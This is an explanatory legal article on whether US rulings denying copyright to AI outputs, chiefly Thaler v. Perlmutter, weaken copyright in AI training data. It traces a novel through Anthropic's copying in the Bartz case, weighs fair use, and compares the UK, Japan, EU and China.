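# Does denying copyright to AI outputs weaken copyright in AI training data? The question in US law

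## The two legal questions and how they could be connected

Generative AI raises two separate questions in US copyright law. The first is whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's outputs, such as text, images, music or code. The second is whether a developer needs permission from the owners of the training data, the works it copies and processes to build the model. A law-school casebook chapter, CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lists both as fundamental questions and discusses different cases under each.

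US courts have answered the question about outputs for the simplest case. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, they held that a picture made by a machine alone has no copyright because an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in March 2026. US courts have not settled the question about training, as Williams (2026) reported on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. But five weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected the defence of one AI developer, Ross Intelligence. Madigan (2026) welcomed that ruling on behalf of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

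Both questions arise under the same statute and concern the same AI systems, so an answer to one may seem to carry over to the other. If the law doesn't protect a model's outputs, perhaps it also weakens the position of the people whose work was used to train the model. Testing that idea requires some copyright law and a fairly exact understanding of where an AI system makes copies.

### What copyright protects and what an owner can forbid

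Section 102 of the Copyright Act (Title 17 of the U.S. Code) protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The bar for originality is low. The House committee that reported the Act in 1976 wrote that a work does not need novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit to meet it, and counted catalogues and computer programs among literary works. "Fixed" means recorded in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. The Act does not define "author", but courts have read the word to mean a human author, a rule known as the human-authorship requirement. Lawyers call the question of whether something meets all these conditions "copyrightability".

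Section 102 also does not protect ideas, methods or discoveries, however an author has expressed them. For example, a novelist's copyright covers her sentences but not the idea of a narrator with a bad memory.

The committee also distinguished works from copies, which matters for AI. In its usage, a book is only a copy. The work is what the author wrote, and the same work can be in a printed volume, on microfilm or on punch cards. A copy can also exist without containing any work of authorship. So a file produced by a computer may contain nothing that copyright protects, even if it reads like a short story.

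Copyright begins when the author creates the work. The trial judge in *Thaler* explained that registration with the Copyright Office confirms a right that already exists and allows the owner to bring an infringement claim.

Section 106 of the U.S. Code's copyright title, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives the copyright owner exclusive rights "to do and to authorize" certain acts. The most important for training is the reproduction right, the right to make copies. The owner also has the right to prepare derivative works, meaning works based on an earlier one, such as a translation, an abridgment or a film version, and controls distribution to the public, public performance and public display. The words "to authorize" are the basis of licensing. A licence is the owner's permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, at whatever price and on whatever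 terms the two sides agree. It can also be free and open to anyone. For example, researchers at Cornell trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on roughly 70 million pictures whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences.

A copyright owner who sues over unlicensed copying must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) takes this test from *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The copy need not be complete or word for word, since substantial similarity to the original is enough. An owner who proves both points has a prima facie case, which wins unless the defendant has a defence.

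### Fair use

For AI developers the main defence is fair use, which excuses some copying that the owner never permitted. Judges invented the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 107 in 1976. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples and then tells courts to consider four factors:

1. "The purpose and character of the use." Courts ask whether the use is commercial, and whether it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. They call a use of that second kind transformative, and it favours the defendant. Some courts also ask whether the copier had lawful access to the work.
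2. "The nature of the copyrighted work." Copying a novel is generally harder to excuse than copying a factual work.
3. "The amount and substantiality of the portion used", which courts weigh against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. The effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. The U.S. Copyright Office discusses lost sales, lost licensing fees and market dilution, the theory that outputs which infringe nothing still harm the market for the training works by competing with them in great numbers.

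The defendant carries the burden of proof. There is no formula for adding up the factors, and the 1976 House committee thought that "no generally applicable definition is possible". But courts insist on examining the defendant's copying use by use.

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* shows how much the first factor can depend on which use a court examines. Warhol had made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later his foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court judged the licensing, not the making of the print. A magazine illustration of Prince had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, so the first factor weighed against the foundation. Justice Gorsuch added that the factor might well have favored the foundation if it had displayed the same image in a nonprofit museum.

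AI cases divide the same way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary of a suit by book authors, the judge applied the four factors separately to the copies that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used in training and to the copies it kept in a library, and reached different results.

### One novel's path through an AI system

*The Lost Night*, a novel by lead plaintiff Andrea Bartz, can serve as an example from that suit. It is one of four of her novels that Anthropic copied, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) traces the copying in unusual detail. The judge found that at least one book by each plaintiff went through every stage of the copying, but did not name the books. After the first stage, *The Lost Night* therefore stands in for whichever of Bartz's novels went through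 every stage.

Anthropic acquired *The Lost Night* first from pirate libraries and later in print. In early 2021 one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and the company later took millions more from two other pirate libraries. All three included *The Lost Night*. In 2024 a new hire sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and turned to buying print books in bulk. Contractors cut the bindings off these books, including *The Lost Night*, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each download and each scan made a copy, so the reproduction right was at issue before any training began. The legal questions at this point are whether the developer had a licence and, if not, whether fair use covers the acquisition. A file's presence on the open internet does not answer either question because, as the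 U.S. Copyright Office notes, "publicly available" does not mean authorised.

To build the dataset, engineers next chose sets of books from the library and made a working copy of each. They then made a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers. Software made another copy by converting the cleaned text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. Anthropic conceded that it could not practically estimate the total number of copies it had made. Each copy may infringe the reproduction right, and deleting it afterwards does not undo any infringement. If a developer abridges or rewrites texts during this preparation, the derivative-work right may also apply.

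A model is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and adjustable numbers, called weights, which training corrects in many small steps. In the Copyright Office's toy example, the structure is *ax* + *b*, and setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 gives the function 2*x* + 5. Different values of *a* and *b* give a different output for the same input. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, after "There are few", from a line in *Pride and Prejudice*, it makes "people" slightly more likely. The program repeats this process for each token in the passage and across an enormous number of other passages.

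Training also makes copies, because the developer loads the dataset onto fast storage and the computers hold portions of it in memory. Whether those brief copies count as copies under the law depends on how long they last. One appeals court found that software loaded into a computer's memory was fixed when it stayed long enough for a technician to view it. Another found that fragments of a television programme were not fixed when a buffer held each one for no more than 1.2 seconds. This may matter little in practice, since the developer has already made many lasting copies by then.

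Training produces a file of weights, and the most disputed point in the whole argument is whether that file contains a copy of the novel. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the images it was trained on take up about 80,000, a ratio that no compression could achieve. That is a good argument that a model doesn't store everything, but a weaker one about any single work, because a model can memorise some works and not others. If a model reproduces a passage that the user did not supply, the passage must be in the weights in some form, much as a JPEG file holds a photograph as a list of coefficients.

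Early rulings in California differed on whether a model can itself infringe copyright in its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge called the theory that the model was an infringing derivative work "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that it could produce their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the plaintiffs alleged that protected material remained inside the model, and the judge let the claim go forward. The Copyright Office accepts that distinction and says that weights raise an infringement question when they have retained substantial protected expression. In Bartz's case, the judge assumed that the models held "compressed" copies. The answer affects more people than the original developer, since anyone who downloads weights that contain a copy makes another one.

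The last stage is output. A user types a request, and the model generates a reply one token at a time. In Claude, separate software filtered both the request and the reply, and Bartz and the other plaintiffs did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy of their books. Users of other systems have obtained near-exact film stills and passages of news stories. An output therefore raises its own infringement question, which is whether it reproduces or adapts someone's protected expression. It also raises the question answered in *Thaler*, whether the new text has an author. Authorship had not been in question since Bartz finished her manuscript, because the stages in between involved only copying.

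Outputs can also become training data. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the process into eight stages, from the creative work to the adjustment of the finished system, and stress that it does not simply run from data to outputs. Developers already have models write captions for pictures or rewrite human texts, and then train other models on the results. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Material that may have no author is then at the start of the chain, where *The Lost Night* was.

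### Three claims in the word "undermines"

The suggestion that the output ruling undermines copyright in training data contains three claims, each about a different part of the law.

The boldest claim is that the ruling takes rights away from the owners of training works. Bartz had an enforceable copyright in *The Lost Night* before *Thaler*, and on this view it is now weaker. For this to be true, the ruling would have to change either the validity of her copyright, which she must prove first in court, or the list of acts that section 106 lets her forbid.

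A more modest version of the argument leaves the author's rights intact and concerns the developer's fair use defence. Fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying and partly on its effect on the market, and the legal status of outputs might affect how a judge assesses both. It could hurt developers if the judge doubts that copying novels to produce text without an author serves the purpose of copyright. But it could help them if the judge reasons that publishers and studios will pay less for text that nobody can own, so that outputs compete less with human books.

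The remaining claim is about different works, namely training data that AI made. Suppose a company collects a million answers from its chatbot and a rival copies them to train its own model. The company can show copying fairly easily. To win a copyright case, it must also show that it owns a valid copyright in the answers, and it may not have one because of the human-authorship requirement.

The output ruling does not change Bartz's copyright. The ruling's effect on fair use is unsettled, with serious arguments on both sides. But copyright does not protect AI-generated training data, at least where no person contributed enough to count as its author.

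## What US courts have ruled about AI outputs

The main US ruling on AI outputs is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039 (D.C. Cir. 2025). Judge Millett wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The ruling is narrower than its reputation, largely because Thaler's copyright application listed an AI system as the work's sole author.

### A picture with a machine as its author

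Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a generative AI system called the Creativity Machine. It made a picture, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and applied to register with the Copyright Office. On the form, he listed the Creativity Machine as the author and himself only as the claimant, the person who would own the copyright. He described the work as "Created autonomously by machine".

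The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider. He confirmed that no human had created the picture, but argued that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute or case law. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal in February 2022. A federal trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", and the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025.

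The appeals court held that the Copyright Act covers only work "authored in the first instance by a human being". The words "in the first instance" allow for companies, because under the Act's work-made-for-hire rules an employer counts as the author of what its employees create. A film studio, for example, can own a copyright from the moment the work exists. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. The court answered that an employer is only "considered the author" under the Act, meaning that the copyright in a human creator's work passes to the employer, so there is no copyright to pass on if no human created the work.

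### How the court read the word "author"

Since the Act does not define "author", the judges looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. A copyright belongs to its author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren can inherit the right to cancel earlier transfers. Selling a copyright requires a signature. The provision on unpublished works mentions the author's nationality and domicile, and the definition of a joint work depends on what its authors intended. Machines have no heirs, signatures, nationality or intentions. Where Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as equipment that people own and repair.

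The court relied on all these provisions together and did not claim that any one of them is a condition of authorship. A single counterexample therefore does little to weaken its argument. An author may be childless, for example, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books although the law of the time barred them from owning the copyright. But the argument is still a judgment about the best reading of a statute, and Congress could change the statute.

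The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office put a human-origin requirement in its practice manual in 1973, and the judges inferred that Congress accepted that meaning of "author" when it used the word again in the 1976 Act. They found further support in CONTU, a commission Congress created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. CONTU concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument" that contributes no authorship. This is weaker evidence than the Act's text, because CONTU published its conclusion in 1978, two years after the Act passed. For the earlier period, the court had only summaries of meetings at which no member suggested that a computer could be an author, which is weak evidence that everyone had rejected the idea.

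Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from creating with AI. The court replied that people can still copyright work they make with AI's help, and that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives. It acknowledged that a future machine might, citing the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, but left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

### What the court left open

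Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. He first made this argument in the trial court, after telling the Copyright Office that the machine had worked on its own. The trial judge ruled that Thaler had given up the argument, and he challenged that ruling in only one sentence on appeal. The D.C. Circuit said it could not consider the argument. It therefore never decided whether someone who builds or operates an AI system can be the author of its output, which is the argument almost anyone else seeking copyright in AI-assisted work would make first.

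The judges wrote in the opinion that the human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". They did not choose among these three candidates or specify how much any of them would have to do to qualify as the author.

The court also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, because the Act was enough to decide the case. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued that this word, too, means only human beings. If the Office is right, Congress could not give copyright to purely machine-made work by ordinary legislation, but if the requirement comes only from the Act, Congress could remove it.

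The court did not decide how much a human must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright. It noted that the Copyright Office had rejected some claims that named a human author, and that critics, including the Motion Picture Association, objected to the Office's threshold. It called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named only a machine as the author.

### The Supreme Court's refusal

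In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". This question was broader than the one the D.C. Circuit had answered, because a person might contribute something that is neither direct nor traditional. The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

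The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves the lower court's judgment in place between the parties, but it does not endorse the reasoning or set a precedent. Some law-firm notes were therefore wrong to tell clients that the refusal made the human-authorship rule national law. The Court hears only a small fraction of the thousands of petitions it receives each year, and it normally gives no reason for turning one down. It may do so because the lower courts do not disagree, or because the facts are unusual.

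*Thaler* therefore binds the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and later panels of the D.C. Circuit. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow it, but they probably will in a case with the same facts, because other appeals courts have reached similar conclusions about non-human creators in cases that did not involve AI. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, has held that authors must be human. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, has ruled that a monkey could not sue over photographs it took, and that copyright was not meant for the creations of divine beings.

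The Copyright Office handles registration for the whole country and applies the human-authorship requirement to every application, so in practice the rule operates nationally. However, an applicant can challenge a refusal in a federal court outside Washington, D.C., where the judge does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. One such challenge is under way in Colorado.

### How much a person has to contribute

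Most people who make things with AI describe what they want, reject some results, choose others and edit them, which Thaler said he had not done. The fullest guide to copyright in such work is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). The report carries weight because the Office decides what to register, but judges interpret the Act for themselves, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Thaler*. Much of what follows is therefore an agency's view, which could change when courts examine it.

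Thaler's picture is at the bottom of the scale, with no human contribution on the record. A picture made from a single prompt is just above it, but the Office finds no author there either. A prompt's text may have its own copyright if it is creative enough, but that copyright does not extend to the output. In the Office's view, a prompt gives instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the AI system determines how to express them.

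The Office takes this reasoning from cases about people who hire others. In one, a nonprofit organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the artist was an author, and a lower court had already made clear that suggestions and directions were not enough to make the organisation an author too. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps. He was the author because the printer only carried out his design. The cases differ in whether the person following the instructions made expressive choices.

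The Office tested this with a prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe over the Sunday newspaper. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the system fills gaps in its instructions. The user did not choose the cat's breed, for example. The same prompt can also produce a different picture each time. Some systems let users fix a number, called a seed, so that a repeated prompt gives nearly the same image, but this does not necessarily mean the user chose what is in it.

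Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagreed, arguing in their comments to the Office that a person whose prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The Office limited its January 2025 conclusion to "current generally available technology" and accepted that a future system might give users so much control that the machine's part became mechanical. An applicant using a newer system that gives users more control could therefore accept the Office's legal test and still argue that the facts it relied on are out of date.

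A court in California has been asked to find that nobody owns Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-generated drum with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. According to NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, broadcast in August 2026, a young Indonesian man made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts, and it became popular with children around the world. The request comes from the company behind *Steal a Brainrot*, a hit game that uses the character. A lawyer for Mementum Lab, the French company that represents the creator, points out that a 30-second drawing can have copyright. He is right that copyright does not depend on effort, but the Copyright Office's objection is that a person writing prompts, unlike a person drawing, does not choose every line. The court may never decide whether the character has copyright, because Mementum has not tried to register one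 in the US and is relying on trademark law, which protects signs that identify where goods come from.

Repeated prompting is harder to classify. The Office considers it no different from using one prompt. In a passage that the National Law Review quoted, it compares revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Authors Guild likened it to a roulette wheel, but the Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the picture matches what she had in mind.

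A 1951 federal appeals court decision about engravings gives the painter comparison some support. The court remarked that bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, might change an engraver's copy, and that the engraver could adopt the accident as his own. Some commenters used this idea of authorship by adoption to argue that an AI user becomes the author of an output by accepting it. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, replied that a customer who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery has not painted it. His example fits a user who picks from a finished batch better than one who revises after each attempt. But the engraving case offers little support to the user who revises, because the engraver made the rest of the plate by hand.

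In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Jason Allen is asking a court in Colorado to decide this. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, refining the picture over many rounds of prompts, and it won an art award at a state fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen sued in September 2024 and asked the judge in August 2025 to rule without a trial. He equates using Midjourney with using a camera, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Edward Lee, a professor, filed a brief supporting him in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Midjourney created the expression Allen wants to own, and asks for a ruling in the government's favour. News coverage showed no decision by early December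 2026.

Allen's comparison has precedent. In 1884 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a photograph is only a machine's product, because the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The camera recorded a scene he had composed. Allen has to show that his prompts determined the picture's contents in a similar way. CONTU's view that a computer does only what a person directs it to do could even help him, since it makes the person directing the machine look like the author. The Office's case against Allen depends on Midjourney following directions much less closely than that.

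### Arranging and editing AI material

A person who arranges AI material can get copyright in the arrangement. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Copyright Office's guidance that someone may select or arrange such material creatively enough that the whole is an original work. The best-known example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. In February 2023 the Office limited its registration to the human-written text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, excluding the pictures themselves. This copyright is thin, so copying a single picture probably wouldn't infringe it, though reproducing whole pages might.

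Selection can also happen inside one picture. Kent Keirsey of the company Invoke made the image *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by inpainting, which means marking part of a picture and having the AI system generate only that part again. Invoke recorded the process on video to show his choices, and the Office registered the image. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office Become More Receptive to AI-Generated Works* (2025) argues that this registration makes the Office's position on prompts alone less important. The argument has some merit, because each new patch of the picture is still AI output. But unlike someone who only writes prompts, a user who works region by region decides what goes where. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reads the Office as accepting that some pictures made this way are original enough, so not every use of the technique will qualify.

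Work a person does directly has the strongest claim to copyright. If an illustrator uploads her own drawing and asks an AI to colour it, she keeps her copyright in whatever remains visible of the drawing. If a writer rewrites an AI-generated draft heavily enough, he can hold copyright in his changes too. The Copyright Office does not object to the use of AI as an assistant, for example to remove a crowd from a film scene or to suggest an outline that a novelist then writes from. In these cases the person still makes the expressive choices in the finished work.

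Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and the registration covers only the human contribution. On those terms, the Copyright Office registered hundreds of works containing AI material between March 2023 and January 2025. A single file, such as an illustrated book, can therefore contain copyrighted text and AI-generated pictures that have no copyright.

### No ruling on training

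None of this decides whether a developer may copy someone's novel to train a model. The D.C. Circuit opened its opinion by asking whether "a non-human machine" can be an author under the Copyright Act. Thaler was challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register one picture. Nobody accused anyone of infringement, and the judges did not discuss fair use or ask how Thaler had trained the Creativity Machine. They interpreted the word "author", which determines whether a work gets copyright at all, but not the list of acts that a copyright owner can forbid or the exceptions to it.

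The opinion also gives no support for reading a wider policy into the result. The judges said they were applying the statute "as it is written", and declined to "wade into technologically uncharted copyright waters". They declined to say whether Thaler himself could have been the author of the picture, a question much closer to the case than training is. They also did not consider whether a model's weights can have copyright. *Thaler* has since been used in a fair use argument in the Mosaic litigation, which is about training, but that argument goes beyond what the D.C. Circuit held.

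The Copyright Office also kept the subjects apart, covering outputs in its 2025 report and leaving the training of models on copyrighted works, and any related licensing and liability, to a separate volume.

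## Why an output that nobody owns can still infringe

In its strictest form, the claim that the output ruling frees developers to train without permission is a short argument:

1. AI outputs have no copyright.
2. Developers copy works for training in order to produce outputs.
3. Therefore, developers need no licence to copy works for training.

Both premises need qualifying, because *Thaler* covers only output with no human author, and developers train some models for tasks other than producing text or pictures, such as sorting images.

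But even if both premises were true without exception, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises describe what the developer makes, while the conclusion is about the rights in what the developer copies. The argument depends on an unstated premise that copying requires no licence when the copier is making something that has no copyright.

The Copyright Act doesn't require an output to be copyrightable before it can infringe. An owner must prove a valid copyright and the copying of original elements, both of which concern the owner's own work. The Act defines "copies" as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". A copy therefore has to contain somebody's work, but the person or machine that made it need not have added anything.

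### The photocopy

Suppose a student photocopies a whole novel. The photocopier makes no creative choices and the student only presses a button, so nobody gets a new copyright in the photocopy. The photocopy still reproduces the novel, so it infringes unless the student has a licence or a defence such as fair use. Under the strict argument, nobody would need a licence to photocopy a book, because photocopies have no copyright of their own and people copy books in order to produce them.

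Works that federal employees write as part of their jobs are another example. The Act excludes these works from US copyright, but if an agency's staff put a photographer's picture on the cover of a pamphlet without permission, the photographer can still sue the government for infringement. Similarly, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, an AI case, the training infringed even though the tool's outputs were uncopyrighted judicial opinions.

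Most AI outputs, unlike a photocopy of a novel, contain no recognisable part of any training work. A developer could fairly raise this difference. It is a good reason to think that most outputs infringe nothing, because they don't contain anyone else's expression, but whether they have copyrights of their own is irrelevant. The difference also doesn't apply to the copies made before the model produced any output. Anthropic's scans of *The Lost Night* contained the whole novel, just as the student's photocopy does.

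Infringement is something people do with a work. In *Infringing Uses, Not Works*, McFarlin argues from the *Warhol* decision that there is no such thing as an infringing work, because any work could conceivably have a use that does not infringe. Even without going that far, a lawyer can accept that one use of a work may be lawful and another unlawful, whether or not anyone owns the work.

The strict argument's conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Bracha (2024), in *Generating Derivatives*, argues that training extracts patterns and other information that copyright does not protect, so copies made only for that purpose either fall outside copyright or qualify as fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office disagrees that such copies fall outside copyright. It says that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works "clearly" involves the reproduction right, and most commenters on the point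 agreed or did not dispute it. This disagreement is about training, and neither position depends on who owns the outputs.

In the student article *Tipping the Scale*, Chen connects the two rules more loosely. Chen treats training, infringing outputs and ownership of outputs as separate questions, and argues that neither training nor typical outputs infringe. Chen then describes the lack of copyright in outputs as a counterweight that protects human creators. That may fairly describe how the law as a whole balances the two sides, but the training rule doesn't follow from the output rule, and a legislature could change either one alone.

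### Infringing works that the Act itself leaves unprotected

Section 103 of the Act, which covers works that reuse earlier material, presupposes that a work can infringe while having no copyright. Subsection (a), as printed in OpenJurist's *17 U.S.C. § 103*, withholds protection from "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully". According to the accompanying legislative notes, Congress wanted to stop infringers from gaining a copyright by breaking the law. The notes give the example of an unauthorised translation of a novel, which "could not be copyrighted at all". The owner of an anthology that includes one poem without permission loses protection only for that poem and can still sue someone who copies the whole book.

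In the translation example, the translation lacks copyright because it infringes, so the lack of copyright can't also be a defence to the infringement. Otherwise, a translator who was denied copyright under section 103(a) for translating without a licence could cite that denial as proof that no licence was needed.

Under subsection (b), the copyright in a new version covers only what its author added, and does not "affect or enlarge" any copyright in the older material. According to the notes, this point is "commonly misunderstood", and the new copyright has no effect "one way or the other" on the status of the original. The provision is about new versions that have copyright, but it would be strange if an uncopyrighted version could weaken the rights in the original when a copyrighted version could not.

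Section 103(a) can also affect people who write with AI. Suppose a novelist builds a chapter around an AI draft, and the draft includes a page from someone else's book. If that use is unlawful, the novelist has no protection for the part of the chapter that uses the page, even if she did not recognise the page. If the use is fair, it is lawful, and according to the notes, a new work can then have copyright without the earlier owner's consent.

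But section 103(a) applies only where the new work employs the protected material, so it does not remove protection from everything people make with an unlawfully trained model. A story written with the help of a model trained on pirated novels may employ no material from them.

### Comparing four legal systems

If the output rule determined the training rule, countries that agree about outputs would also agree about training. The UK, Japan, the EU and China do not fit that pattern. Their positions below are as of late 2025.

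A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI generated content in the UK* begins with the ordinary UK rule that the human author of a literary or artistic work owns its copyright. The UK is unusual in also protecting computer-generated works with no human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is the person who made the arrangements for creating it. The UK's exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs a licence.

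To be protected in Japan, a work must express thoughts or sentiments creatively, which generally requires a human contribution. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets a developer copy works for data analysis without a licence, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in them and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

In EU law, a work, including AI output, has copyright only if it reflects an author's own creative choices. For example, the barrister Clive Elliott KC describes an opinion by an adviser to the EU's highest court that would protect a reconstructed Latin text if the editor's choices in filling the gaps were creative enough. On training, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out, and the EU's AI Act is written on the assumption that this exception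 can cover model training.

China's courts have been more willing than US authorities to treat a person who prompts an AI as the author of its output. Friedmann contrasts the US Copyright Office's refusals with the Beijing Internet Court's decision to protect an AI-generated image, and accuses the Office of demanding more control from AI users than from painters or photographers. The Chinese decision still depended on a human contribution, so it does not reject the principle in *Thaler*. China's copyright statute has no specific exception for commercial AI training, and its courts had not settled how far the general rules allow it.

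| | Commercial training generally needs a licence | Commercial training generally needs no licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Some AI outputs have copyright that US authorities would refuse** | UK; China (training rule unsettled) | None of the four |
| **Outputs without a human creative contribution have no copyright, with no broader rule for prompts** | EU, if the owner has opted out | Japan; EU, if the owner has not opted out |

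The EU is the clearest counterexample to the strict argument. A machine-made picture has no copyright there, but a developer needs a licence to train on the work of an owner who has opted out. If the owner withdraws the opt-out, the developer no longer needs a licence, and the picture still has no copyright. Japan has similar rules on outputs but reaches a different result on training.

The empty cell matters less. It would hold a country that grants copyright in AI outputs and also lets developers train on copyrighted work without a license. Such a country would show that protecting outputs does not commit a country to licensing, but that question is outside the strict argument, and four legal systems are too few to draw a conclusion from the gap.

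Another reason for caution is that most, and perhaps all, of the countries that protect computer-generated works adopted the rule before this kind of AI existed, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AI and copyright a reply to Matt Hervey* (2023) observes. In 1988, the UK Parliament was not weighing the ownership of outputs against the needs of AI developers. The UK government did consider training and outputs together in a consultation that opened in December 2024. It favoured creating an opt-out exception for training and removing protection for computer-generated works, but treated these as separate changes to the law.

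Foreign law does not bind US judges, and US fair use is more flexible than these statutory exceptions. The comparison therefore shows only that a legal system can combine the two rules in different ways without contradicting itself. A US judge might still consider the copyright status of outputs as one fact among many when weighing fair use.

### Can a machine make a derivative work?

Section 101 of the Copyright Act gives some support to the idea that machine-made material is harder to treat as infringing. It uses the language of authorship to define derivative works, the adaptations that a copyright owner has the right to control.

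The first of the definition's two sentences covers "a work based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, abridgment, film version or any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". The second covers editorial revisions, annotations and similar modifications that, as a whole, "represent an original work of authorship".

Suppose a company has an AI system translate *The Lost Night* into French without permission, and nobody revises the result. If a derivative work must be an original work of authorship, and only a human can be an author, the French text is not a derivative work. The company would not have infringed the derivative-work right, although a human translator who did the same job would have. On this reading, companies could avoid infringing that right by using AI instead of people.

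Whether the authorship language applies to the whole definition is an old dispute. In the best-known case, a company called A.R.T. bought notecards and small lithographs by the artist Annie Lee, mounted them on ceramic tiles under clear epoxy resin, and resold them. Lee sued, arguing that the tiles were derivative works. The trial judge ruled against her because mounting a picture on a tile was not original enough to be a work of authorship. Lee replied that the sentence about translations and adaptations does not mention originality.

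The Seventh Circuit did not decide which reading was right. Judge Easterbrook (1997), in *Annie Lee and Annie Lee & Friends Company, Inc. v. A.R.T. Company*, noted that courts and respected commentators had supported both. He assumed for the sake of argument that Lee's was correct but ruled against her because A.R.T. had not recast, transformed or adapted her pictures, which still showed exactly what they had shown when they left her studio. He worried that a broader definition would require an artist's permission for any alteration, even cutting a notecard in half.

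The Ninth Circuit had already ruled the other way in *Mirage Editions* (1988), holding that a company infringed by mounting pages from an art book on tiles. A.R.T. later tried to register one of its tiles, and the Register of Copyrights told the company the tile could not have a copyright separate from the notecard on it. So in the Ninth Circuit, a tile could infringe the derivative-work right even though nobody could own a copyright in it. Many scholars have criticized *Mirage Editions*, mainly arguing that mounting a picture doesn't change it. That criticism would not apply to a machine translation of a novel.

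Another Ninth Circuit decision addressed the principle more directly. Galoob, a toy company, sold the Game Genie, a device that sat between a Nintendo console and a game cartridge and changed up to three features of a game, for example by giving a character more lives. Nintendo claimed that the altered displays were derivative works. In *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.*, Judge Farris (1992) rejected the claim because the Game Genie did not incorporate any part of a game in a "concrete or permanent form". But he also wrote that a derivative work can infringe without meeting the conditions for copyright protection.

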